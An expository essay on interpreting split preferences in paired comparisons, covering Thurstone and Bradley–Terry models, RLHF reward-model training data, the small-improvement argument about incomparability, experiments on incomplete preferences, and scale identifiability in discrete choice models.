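# What a Split Preference Means: Unsure Evaluators or Nearly Equal Options

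## How comparisons produce a 60–40 split

Paired comparison measures things that have no ready-made unit. People look at two items at a time and pick the one that is better, heavier, or sweeter, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a score for each item. Psychologists used it in the 1920s to score handwriting and children's drawings, and food companies have long used it in taste tests. Developers of language models now use it in training. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and their choices train a reward model, a second model that gives each response a score called its reward. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

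Evaluators, the people who compare responses, often disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Suppose they compare responses A and B 100 times and choose A 60 times and B 40 times, a 60–40 split. One explanation is that they see A and B as nearly equal in value, so small things decide the choice. Another is that one response is much better, but the evaluators have trouble telling which. In the first case, it hardly matters which response a language model learns to give, but in the second it may matter a great deal.

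### From choices to training data

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the basic procedure at OpenAI. Their labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and picked the better summary. The reward model then learned from these choices by minimising, for each pair, the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}}), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

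where $r_{\text{win}}$ is the reward of the summary that the labeler picked and $r_{\text{lose}}$ the reward of the other. The loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser, so each training step pushes the two rewards apart in the direction of the choice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. The only thing that enters from the human side is which response won. A labeler who agonised for five minutes and one who saw the answer at once contribute the same label.

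Many collections also force evaluators to choose. In *PAWS* (2026), a robotics study, ten people watched pairs of video clips of a robot and picked one clip from each pair, with no option to call a tie. An evaluator who sees no difference in quality still has to pick, and so does one who suspects a large difference but cannot tell which clip is better.

The number of people who judge each pair varies a lot, and it is often just one. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison, and kept one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) likewise describes data in which each response is compared only once. With one label per pair, there is no split to observe, so the 60–40 exists only as a probability that the reward model estimates from choices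 on similar pairs.

Even when several people judge the same pair, their split may never reach the reward model. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements per pair on a six-step scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, then averaged the three that agreed most with each other. If three of five annotators call the first response better and two call the second better, the three that agree most are those on the same side, so the dataset records a 60–40 split as unanimous. If two of three annotators find the first response slightly better and the third finds the second slightly better, the average is a third of a step, which rounds to zero, and Wang and colleagues leave such pairs out of reward-model training. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps only comparisons with at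 least two labels and uses the fraction of annotators on each side as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1.

### Perceived value, value gap and spread

Two statistical models dominate the analysis of such choices, and one picture of the evaluator fits both. Each option has a true value, meaning its value by the evaluators' own standard. At the moment of judging, an evaluator perceives that value plus some error, and picks whichever option seems better:

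$$\text{choose A when} \quad v_A + e_A > v_B + e_B.$$

The value gap, $v_A - v_B$, is how much better A really is by that standard. The spread, $s$, is the standard deviation of $e_A - e_B$. It measures how much the perceived value gap varies around the true one from one judgement to the next. We assume the errors average to zero, which may not hold.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, built the first of the two models on this idea. He noticed that the same observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that perceived value fluctuates around a typical level. He let the size of the fluctuation differ from item to item, because an ambiguous specimen of handwriting looks excellent on one occasion and mediocre on the next, while a plain one hardly moves. If the two errors have standard deviations $\sigma_A$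 and $\sigma_B$ and correlation $\rho$, the spread is

$$s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

The correlation term accounts for influences that affect how the evaluator sees both options. A generous mood makes both seem better, which cancels in the comparison and lowers the spread. A contrast effect, where a good option makes the other look worse, raises the spread.

With normally distributed errors, the Thurstone model gives the probability of choosing A as

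$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In words, the split depends on how many spreads wide the value gap is.

The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952, replaces the bell curve with the very similar logistic curve:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

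Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference between their scores. The reward-model loss above uses this formula with rewards as the scores, and the difference between two fitted rewards is the reward gap. A 60–40 split means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the reward gap is $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, reports that the two models give very similar results in applications. The Bradley–Terry formula has no separate symbol for the spread because the scores absorb it, so we can't tell from a fit whether the value gap and the spread are both small or both large.

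### Three pairs with the same split

In a close pair, two summaries of the same news article are both accurate and readable, but A is slightly better because it keeps a useful date that B drops. Evaluators have all the information they need, and their perceptions vary only a little, depending on how much they care about dates that day. If the value gap is 0.25 and the spread is 1, the Thurstone model gives $\Phi(0.25/1) = \Phi(0.25)$, or a 59.9% chance that an evaluator prefers A.

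Now imagine two answers to a question about a drug dose. Answer A has the right dose and answer B has a wrong one. By the evaluators' own standard this is a large difference, since anyone who asks about a dose wants the correct one, so the value gap is 2.5, ten times that of the summaries. But most evaluators cannot check the dose. They go by tone, by layout, by a half-remembered leaflet, and these cues point all over the place. With a spread of 10, the model gives $\Phi(2.5/10) = \Phi(0.25)$ once more. This is the unclear pair. (The units are arbitrary, as long as both pairs use the same ones.)

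The same coincidence can arise with other numbers. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, considered three increasingly ambiguous handwriting specimens. Suppose the errors on specimens A, B and C have standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.25, and that B is better than A by 1 and C better than B by 1.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the spreads are about 1.80 for the first pair and 2.70 for the second, so each gap in value is about 0.55 spreads. Judges would pick B over A and C over B each 71% of the time, although the second gap is 50% larger. Thurstone was challenging the rule, then close to an axiom in his field, that differences people notice equally often are equal. He thought the rule was probably safe for lifted weights, where every cylinder looks alike, but doubtful for English compositions.

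The drug example also shows where the assumption of zero average error can fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "confidence bias", in which evaluators prefer a fluent wrong answer, among the common errors in preference data. If the wrong dose is written more confidently, nearly everyone's errors favor it, and the split moves towards the wrong answer. A larger spread of errors does not describe this shared bias. The example of the unclear pair leaves the bias out and assumes that evaluators' errors are only noise.

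A third kind of pair gives the same split without any noise. Suppose A is a detailed answer and B a brief one, and 60% of evaluators firmly prefer detail while 40% firmly prefer brevity. In this divided pair, no evaluator is unsure or finds the two answers equal. When Thurstone extended his law from one observer to a group, he called the step safe only if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features. Bradley reports a small real case in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, each making five comparisons per pair of diets. One taster chose the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the other chose it in 7 of 10. Pooled, it won 8 of 20, a 40–60 split that describes neither taster.

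### Why being unsure is not enough

In the unclear pair, an evaluator who is 60% sure that A is right, and who has to pick the better answer, picks A. Asked again with the same evidence, they pick A again. A hundred evaluators with identical evidence and leanings would therefore split 100–0 rather than 60–40, however unsure each of them felt.

A split therefore needs something that varies, either between people or between occasions. For the drug dose it could be that one evaluator once worked in a pharmacy, another remembers the adult dose and misapplies it, and a third reads only the first line. Guessing is another source, since an evaluator with no leaning at all may as well toss a coin. If a fifth of the evaluators can check the dose and the rest toss coins, A gets 20% from the first group and 40% from the second, and there is the 60–40 again. (The errors in this version do not follow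 a bell curve, but nothing in the split gives that away.)

The models apply whether the variation is within one judge or between judges. Thurstone first stated his law for a single observer who judges the same pair many times, then extended it to many judges who each judge once. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each annotator has a fixed bias and that the only randomness is in which annotator gets the pair. They add that randomness within the judgement leads to the same formula.

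Both sorts of variation appear in real data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every participant picked a usual favourite with the same fixed probability, independently each time, that probability would be about 80%, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. This estimate is rough, because pairs differ in difficulty and the scale included "about the same", but it suggests that individuals waver a good deal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found similar inconsistency in ratings. In two datasets, the same annotator often gave very similar prompts and responses scores at least 15 points apart, and this was true of typical annotators as well as a careless few.

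Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on their own project agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons, give or take 4 points. In MultiPref, two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, and Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that they disagreed on 50.1% of them. Some of those disagreements may involve a tie on one side, so the share with opposite winners could be much lower. These figures also mix the two sources of variation, because two people who each waver will often disagree even if they share every standard.

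### Sampling error

There is one more reason why a count might come out at 60 to 40, and it has nothing to do with the evaluators' minds. A hundred comparisons are a sample. Bradley treats repeated comparisons of one pair as independent trials with a fixed probability, like tosses of a weighted coin, and the standard error of the observed share is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

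or about 5 percentage points. The underlying share could easily be 55% or 65%. Even a pair with an underlying share of exactly 50% would give a split at least as lopsided as 60–40, in one direction or the other, in about 6% of such samples. The formula is also optimistic when a few people supply all the judgements, because ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer each from ten people.

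Real datasets contain only a handful of judgements per pair, so sampling error affects the observed split far more than anything else does. If the underlying split is 60–40, three independent evaluators will be unanimous 28% of the time, and in nearly a quarter of those cases they will all choose the less popular option.

Sampling error is easy to confuse with the spread because both are standard deviations. The spread measures how much a single judgement varies, so collecting more judgements doesn't change it. The standard error measures the uncertainty in the observed share, and raising the number of comparisons from 100 to 10,000 would reduce it to about half a percentage point. But the close pair and the unclear pair have the same underlying share, 59.9%, so the extra comparisons would give a more precise estimate of that share without showing which pair is close and which is unclear.

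## How being unsure differs from judging two options equal

To help tell whether two options are nearly equal or the evaluators are unsure which is better, a researcher can improve one option by a known amount, give the evaluators more information, or find out how much worse the wrong choice would be.

### A bonus of known value

Suppose option B gets a bonus worth 0.5, and every evaluator sees it and agrees on its worth. In the close pair, A led by 0.25 and now trails by 0.25, so the chance of choosing A falls from $\Phi(0.25)$, about 60%, to $\Phi(-0.25)$, about 40%. In the unclear pair, A led by 2.5 and still leads by 2.0, so the chance of choosing A falls only from about 60% to $\Phi(2.0/10) = \Phi(0.2)$, about 58%.

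The bonus changes an evaluator's choice only if that evaluator sees A as ahead by less than 0.5. About 20 evaluators in 100 see the close pair this way, compared with about 2 in 100 for the unclear pair. The number is lower for the unclear pair because most evaluators think one answer is better by several units, but they disagree about which.

The response to a bonus of known value therefore measures the spread. Write $g$ for the value gap, $s$ for the spread, $b$ for the bonus, and $z$ for the number that $\Phi$ turns into the observed share, so that $z = 0.25$ for a 60–40 split. Then

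$$z_{\text{before}} = \frac{g}{s}, \qquad z_{\text{after}} = \frac{g-b}{s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{b}{z_{\text{before}} - z_{\text{after}}}.$$

The spread is 0.5/(0.25 + 0.25) = 1 for the close pair and 0.5/(0.25 − 0.20) = 10 for the unclear pair. Because the bonus provides the unit that the original comparisons lacked, multiplying each spread by 0.25 recovers the value gaps, 0.25 and 2.5.

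Small shifts take a lot of data to measure. Telling 60% from 58% by two standard errors would take about 5,000 comparisons with the bonus and another 5,000 without it. A bonus of 5 would be more practical for the unclear pair, since it would lower A's share to 40%.

A bonus with a known value is also hard to find when the options are pieces of text. Someone could add a useful line about storage to the answer with the wrong dose, but evaluators may disagree about how much the line improves the answer. They may also take it as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which would change their opinion of the dose. Paying evaluators a little for picking B doesn't solve this, because they would then weigh their own gain against the quality of the answer.

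The calculation also assumes that evaluators take their impressions at face value. Suppose, as in one version of the drug example, that a fifth of the evaluators can check the dose and the rest toss coins. Those who can check see a gap of 2.5 and keep choosing A. The others have no leaning, so a bonus of 0.5 makes them all choose B. The split goes from 60–40 to 20–80, a bigger swing than in the close pair. A strong response to a small bonus therefore doesn't prove that the options are close in value. A weak response doesn't prove that the evaluators are unsure either, since evaluators who are divided but have firm preferences would also ignore a small bonus.

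### More information, and the cost of a mistake

If the evaluators of the drug answers read the official leaflet and their spread falls from 10 to 1, the chance of choosing A rises from 60% to $\Phi(2.5)$, over 99%, even though the options haven't changed. The coin tossers also switch to A once they can check the dose. The evaluators of the two summaries have nothing comparable to look up, and rereading the article leaves their split near 60–40.

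This test works because the two spreads have different sources. Facts can remove most of the error about a drug dose, but they can't settle how much a date matters. A procedure that halved both spreads would move both pairs to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, and they would look alike again. The test also needs someone to have the facts. If evaluators get a leaflet they can't follow, their split may stay at 60–40 even if one answer is far better.

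The cost of a mistake differs too. In both pairs, 40% of the choices go to the worse option. Each such choice loses 0.25 in the close pair and 2.5 in the unclear pair, so the average loss per comparison is

$$0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 2.5 = 1.0.$$

A fact-check that always found the better option and cost 0.3 per comparison would be worth buying for the drug answers but not for the summaries. Unlike the bonus test, this calculation needs the value gap, so somebody has to find out which option was better and by how much, perhaps by tracking what happened to people who relied on each answer.

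### Indifference and indecisiveness

Decision theorists and philosophers have long used the bonus test on individuals. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) as a way to detect indifference. A person who finds two options equally good should choose whichever one has a small bonus added. If they still can't choose once the bonus is added, they were not indifferent.

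Economists say a person has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Danan (2005) explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that complete preferences are fairly easy to infer from choices, but incomplete ones are harder. An indecisive person who has to choose will still pick something, and that choice looks just like a preference.

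Philosophers turned the bonus test into an argument about value, called the small-improvement argument. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) trace it to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the assumption that preferences are complete, and to Joseph Raz, who applied it to what is good rather than to what people prefer. Their main example comes from Ruth Chang. Someone compares a career as a clarinetist with one as a lawyer and judges that neither is better. Then the clarinetist's salary goes up by ten dollars. The music career is now better than it was, but it hardly seems to follow that it is better than the legal career. If the two original careers had been exactly equal, it would follow, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. So the original careers were not equal, and if neither was better, then "better", "worse" and "equal"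 do not cover all the possibilities.

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes the same pattern in his own preferences. He has no preference, all things considered, between some options A and B. He prefers A+, a slightly sweetened A, to A, and B+ to B. Yet he has no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+. He adds that this can feel like "tortured ambivalence", which seems different from indifference.

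Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, show that choices can sometimes reveal the difference. They start from the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition of consistent choice. Roughly, if a person is willing to choose A when B is available, then whenever they are willing to choose B from another menu containing both, they must also be willing to choose A. Hare's pattern breaks this rule. From a menu of A and B, he would be willing to take either. When A+ is added, he would be willing to take A+ or B but no longer A, since A+ is better than A. An indifferent person would take only A+, because B is exactly as good as A, and A+ is better than A. Eliaz and Ok weaken the axiom and develop a theory of choice that allows for indecisive people. To use such a test, though, an observer has to know every option a person would be willing to choose, and a single forced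 choice reveals only one.

### Why a small bonus may not settle a choice

The simplest explanation is that the person doesn't know which career is better. One may be better by a good margin, but ten dollars doesn't help them find out which. In that case the small-improvement argument fails at its first step, because "I can't tell that the music career is better" does not mean "the music career is not better". The unclear pair fits this explanation.

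Ignorance doesn't always make a bonus useless, however. *Hard Choices Made Harder* retells a puzzle about two closed boxes, also from *Take the sugar*. A coin toss decides which box holds vacation A and which holds vacation B, and the larger box also holds $20. The chooser has no preference between A and B, even with $20 added to either. So however the coin landed, the chooser doesn't prefer the contents of the larger box. But each box is equally likely to hold either vacation, and only the larger one also holds $20, which seems a good reason to take it. The coin tossers in the drug example are in a similar position, because their evidence about the dose is perfectly balanced and only the bonus gives them a reason to choose.

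Raz took the small-improvement pattern as a sign that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Chang (1997), in her doctoral thesis *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denied that things of value are ever incomparable and argued that there are more ways of comparing them than people usually allow. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) defended a fourth relation beside better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To show that the hard cases are still comparisons, she starts with a music career so bad that the legal career is plainly better, then improves it a little at a time until it becomes the career in the example. She argues that no single small step could turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, so the two careers in the example are comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable"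 is vague. The argument would then resemble the puzzle of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, though removing all of them does.

Vagueness may also explain the original pattern. "Better career" may be vague in the way that "bald" is, with the two careers as a borderline case. John Broome went further and argued that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relied on the principle that if the second option is not better than the first, and it is not definitely false that the first is better than the second, then the first is better. Dorr and colleagues also think the pattern is due to vagueness, but they reject Broome's principle. They imagine a sculptor halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, when there is no definite answer to whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The statue is certainly not lighter than the original bronze,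 and it is not definitely false that it is heavier. Broome's principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze and, by parallel reasoning, lighter than the original bronze and crown together. This would mean that only some of the crown belongs to the statue.

Dorr and colleagues argue for comparability from inferences that nearly everyone accepts. If one paper isn't as good as another, the other is better. If one career is good and another is not, the good one is better. The first inference would fail for two incomparable papers, because neither is as good as the other and neither is better. The second would fail if a good career were incomparable with one that is not good. Dorr and colleagues compare the claim that two comedians are neither equally funny nor one funnier than the other with the remark that a man is "not bald, but not *not* bald". Both remarks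 make sense if "not" means "not definitely".

Chang anticipated this argument. In a borderline case of baldness, she says, people can simply decide either way, while two people who disagree about a hard comparison have a real dispute. Dorr and colleagues answer with a series of careers that runs from one that is not good to one that is, where each career is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the next. At each step, people are inclined to deny that the line between good and not good falls there, yet it has to fall somewhere. This is typical of vagueness, and Dorr and colleagues find no difference between the puzzlement it causes and the puzzlement over hard comparisons. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to this argument in *In defense of value incomparability*.

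Dorr and colleagues also object that "equal" often means equal for present purposes, and a bonus too small to matter for those purposes won't change anyone's answer. Suppose a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would sound silly to ask whether one more term of teaching would have made the first CV better than the second, because the committee never meant that the CVs were equal to the last detail. Likewise, an evaluator who ignores a tiny bonus may have judged the two options equal in the ordinary sense. A useful bonus therefore has to be big enough for evaluators to care about it.

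Whether the value gap used to analyze a split exists at all depends on who is right in this dispute. If Dorr and colleagues are right, any two options that the evaluators' standard applies to can at least be ranked by it, although the ranking may be vague. If two options are incomparable or on a par, no pair of ordinary numbers can represent how they compare, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The model would still return a score, but the score would not measure how much better one option is.

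Forced choices alone can't show which explanation is right, because a Thurstone model that assumes only ignorance can also produce the small-improvement pattern. Suppose A+ is answer A from the unclear pair with an improvement worth 0.5. An evaluator who overrates A will overrate A+ by almost the same amount, so the errors nearly cancel when the two are compared. If the spread for that comparison is 0.1, nearly everyone picks A+ over A. The errors remain large when A+ is compared with B, so the improvement only raises the share who prefer it to B from 60% to $\Phi(3/10)$, about 62%. Giving evaluators more information is a better way to distinguish the explanations. Evaluators who have read the leaflet are no longer ignorant about the dose, but a person with full descriptions of both careers may be as torn as before.

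### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Experimenters have tried to find out how often people are indifferent and how often they are undecided. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) tried to measure indifference by asking 138 people to choose from 50 menus of two to four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants, and people could choose as many options as they liked from each menu. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random for a real reward. People who had chosen only some of its options now picked one to keep, and lost part of a cash payment if they picked something they had not chosen before. People who had chosen everything kept all the cash but got an option at random. Choosing everything was therefore risky only for people who cared which option they got.

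When offered two options, participants chose both 16% of the time. For 100 of the 138 people, Gerasimou could find a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, by setting aside at most 15 of their 50 choices. That limit is generous, although each of his 10,000 simulated random choosers needed at least 25 choices set aside. Among those 100 people, 83% had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking, and the average was more than three ties. Exact or near-exact indifference thus seems common, at least for gift cards. But the reasoning behind the design assumes that people have complete preferences. Someone torn between two options might also choose both, relieved to let a random draw decide.

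An option to wait helps with that problem. In *Are preferences complete?* (Danan and Ziegelmeyer, 2006), participants chose between lotteries and could postpone a decision at a small cost. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries has no reason to pay to postpone. The experiment found that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But paying to wait is not conclusive evidence of incomplete preferences. A person may like to keep options open, or may hope to understand the lotteries better before deciding, in which case the cause is again ignorance.

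*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) looked at whole patterns of choosing and deferring. For most of the people in one group who sometimes deferred, a model with incomplete preferences explained the pattern better than the standard model of rational choice. In that model, a person chooses an option if they prefer it to all the others on the menu, and defers if there is no such option. This is stronger evidence than a single paid delay because the model has to fit both what people chose and when they deferred across different menus.

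Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied indecision that comes from not knowing the odds. In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that conflict with models assuming both complete preferences and Certainty Independence. Under Certainty Independence, mixing the same sure outcome into two options, in the same proportion, should not change which one a person prefers. The conflict could mean that participants' preferences were incomplete or only that they violated Certainty Independence, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a second task to distinguish between these explanations.

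About half of the participants in that task behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In the basic version of the model, named after the economist Truman Bewley, a person considers a range of possible probabilities and prefers one option only if it does better under all of them. The version that fit the data gives less weight to the less plausible probabilities. According to *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, neither mistakes nor distorted views of probability can account for the pattern. The experiment also rules out a kind of indifference in which many differences, each too small to notice, add up to a noticeable one. These participants resemble the evaluators of the unclear pair more than the person with two careers, because a missing fact about the odds kept them from forming a preference.

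A person without a preference still has to answer when the experimenter insists. In *Indecisiveness*, Qiu (2019) models people who try to complete their incomplete preferences when they choose, and tests a way of measuring indecisiveness that gives them a reason to report it truthfully. Qiu suggests that this process could explain why people choose each of two options with some probability rather than always picking the same one. If so, one person's indecision could contribute to a 60–40 split much as errors of perception do.

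## Why Bradley–Terry and Thurstone fits give both cases the same score

If $p$ is A's share of the choices, solving the Thurstone formula for the value gap gives the law of comparative judgement,

$$v_A - v_B = \Phi^{-1}(p)\, s,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. For a 60–40 split that point is 0.253. The value gap is therefore about a quarter of the spread, and comparisons of A with B give no further information about either. All the combinations in this table fit equally well.

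| Value gap | Spread | Share choosing A | Judgements in which one option seems better by more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.1 | 59.9% | 0% |
| 0.25 (close pair) | 1 | 59.9% | 33% |
| 1 | 4 | 59.9% | 81% |
| 2.5 (unclear pair) | 10 | 59.9% | 92% |
| 25 | 100 | 59.9% | 99% |

The judgements behind these identical splits are very different. In two thirds of judgements of the close pair, the evaluator sees a difference of less than one unit between the summaries. In the unclear pair, one answer or the other nearly always seems better by more than that. But a forced choice records only which option seemed better, not by how much.

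Each row of the table is the close pair with its gap and spread multiplied by the same number. We could do this to a whole dataset. If every value and every spread is $c$ times as large, the model's prediction for any pair is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c\,v_A - c\,v_B}{c\,s}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{v_A - v_B}{s}\right),$$

and $c$ cancels. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely, assuming the model is right. The overall scale of values and spreads is not identifiable from choices, a result that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, also prove for reward models that estimate a spread for each response.

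If every pair had the same spread, the fitted gaps would still be in the right proportion to each other, just as a map with no units still shows that one road is twice as long as another. If spreads differ between pairs, the splits no longer determine those proportions. For the close pair and the unclear pair, we have two splits but four unknowns, the two value gaps and the two spreads. Taking one spread as the unit of measurement still leaves three.

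Thurstone saw that he needed further assumptions and arranged them in five cases. Case I is the full law for a single observer, on the assumption that the correlation between errors is the same for every pair. Case II applies the same equation to a group of judges. Case III sets the correlation to zero, and Case IV adds that the options differ only moderately in how ambiguous they are, which makes the equation simple enough to solve by hand for a large scale. In Case V, all options are equally ambiguous. The spread is then $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of one option's errors, and with that standard deviation as the unit,

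$$v_A - v_B = 1.4142\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For a 60–40 split this gives 0.358, whatever the options are. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling".

### Where the spread goes in the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model also treats all pairs as equally hard to judge. To see where the assumption enters, we can write the model with an explicit noise scale $k$, which grows in proportion to the spread:

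$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)/k}}.$$

The usual formula sets $k$ to 1, which means the difference between the errors follows a standard logistic distribution, with a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81. A fitted score is therefore $v/k$ rather than $v$, which is only a change of units if $k$ is the same for every pair. If both $k$ and the value gap are ten times as large for the unclear pair as for the close pair, the two pairs have the same difference in scores.

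*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the assumption in another way, by treating the quality of each response as random and having the model learn its whole distribution. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which these are all Gumbel distributions with the same fixed shape, differing only in location. It can therefore represent one response as better than another, but not as harder to judge.

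Bradley–Terry gives every 60–40 pair the same reward gap, $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. This differs from Case V's 0.358 mainly because the two models use different units. Neither number is meaningfully closer to one of the value gaps, 0.25 or 2.5, than to the other. Even concluding that A is better requires assumptions about the errors, since lopsided errors can make the worse option win most of the time.

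### Taste and scale in models of consumer choice

Economists run into the same problem with discrete choice models, which explain what people choose by the attributes of the options, such as the price and duration of a journey. Each attribute has a coefficient that expresses how much the person cares about it. As Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain, we can write a person's utility from an option as

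$$U = \alpha x + \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $x$ is an attribute, $\alpha$ the person's taste for it, and $\varepsilon$ stands for everything the researcher left out. The number $\sigma$ is called the scale, and it is small when the noise is large. Utility has no units, so we may multiply through by $\sigma$ without changing any choice:

$$U = (\alpha\sigma)\,x + \varepsilon.$$

The data can therefore fix only the product of taste and scale.

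Suppose a researcher studies two groups of commuters. The fitted coefficients are −0.5 per pound of fare and −6 per hour of travel for the first group, and −0.1 and −1.2 for the second. The groups may have identical tastes, even though the second seems to care less about both money and time. The coefficients would differ in this way if crowding, weather and other things the researcher didn't measure had five times as large an effect on the second group's choices. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere warned in 1993 against comparing coefficients between groups without allowing for a difference in scale.

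Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because the scale multiplies both coefficients and cancels. The first group's willingness to pay to save an hour is 6/0.5 = 12 pounds, and the second group's is 1.2/0.1 = 12 pounds.

Dividing one fitted number by another removes the scale only when both have the same scale. The money and time coefficients of one group of commuters meet this condition, but the reward gaps for two pairs of texts don't when one pair is much harder to judge. The close pair and the unclear pair both have a fitted gap of 0.405, so the ratio of their fitted gaps is 1, although the ratio of their true value gaps is 10.

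Including price among the attributes also lets researchers measure the noise. EPFL's *Moneymetric and heteroscedastic specification*, a worked example on Swiss travel choices, fixes the cost coefficient at −1. This puts utility in Swiss francs, so the other coefficients can be read as willingness to pay and the scale can be estimated. Hess and Train similarly write utility in dollars and find that the size of the noise is inversely proportional to the price coefficient. Price serves the same purpose here as the bonus of known value, but a comparison of two answers about a drug dose doesn't include a price.

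Several richer models claim to separate differences in scale, which reflect how noisy each person's choices are, from differences in taste, but Hess and Train argue that none of them does. A person with a high scale has large coefficients on everything, so differences in scale make coefficients large or small together. But tastes can also be correlated. People who respond strongly to a rebate on an efficient appliance tend to respond strongly to cheap financing as well, while people who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and not the loan. If the estimated correlation between the two coefficients is 0.3, we can't tell how much of it comes from scale. A model with a single "scale parameter" attributes all of it to scale because it has no other way to represent correlation.

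### What comparisons with other options add

So far we have compared A and B only with each other. Adding more options can reveal something about spreads, as Thurstone illustrated with three handwriting specimens. Specimens B and C are equally good and both are better than A, but C is much harder to judge. Suppose B and C are better than A by 2, and the errors are independent, with standard deviations of 1 for A, 1 for B and 2.5 for C. Evaluators then split 50–50 between B and C, but they prefer B to A 92% of the time and C to A only 77% of the time.

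No model with equal spreads can fit these numbers, because an even split between B and C would give them the same score, and they would then do equally well against A. If we still assume independent errors, C must be more ambiguous than B. How much more depends on how ambiguous A is, which we can't determine from three splits.

More options help because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of options. With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If each option has its own value and spread, there are $2n$ unknowns, or $2n-2$ after we choose a zero point and a unit.

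| Options | Splits | Unknowns if all pairs share one spread | Unknowns if each option has its own spread | Unknowns if each pair has its own spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 13 | 78 | 12 | 24 | 89 |

The minimum is four options if each has its own spread. An unknown correlation between the errors, the same for all pairs, adds one more unknown and raises the minimum to five.

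If each pair has its own spread, adding options never helps. Thurstone noted that every new split would bring a new unknown, and called the problem "insoluble". Any values that rank the more often preferred option in each pair higher will fit the data perfectly if each pair's spread is set to its value gap divided by $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The data therefore constrain only the order of the values.

For texts, the spread of an evaluator's errors seems likely to depend on which two texts are compared. When an evaluator compares an answer about a drug with an improved version of the same answer, the errors in judging the two nearly cancel. They don't when the evaluator compares it with a different answer, so giving each answer a single number for its ambiguity can't describe both comparisons.

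Having enough splits also doesn't guarantee a solution. If four options have exactly the same value, all six splits are 50–50 whatever the spreads are, so the six equations for six unknowns don't determine any of the spreads. Nearly equal pairs, whose spreads we most want to know, aren't much more informative. If the spread of a 60–40 pair were 10% larger, A's share would fall by less than one percentage point, to 59.1%. The same change would take a 90–10 pair to about 88–12. If the value gaps were known, each comparison of the 90–10 pair would carry about 14 times as much statistical information about its spread as a comparison of the 60–40 pair.

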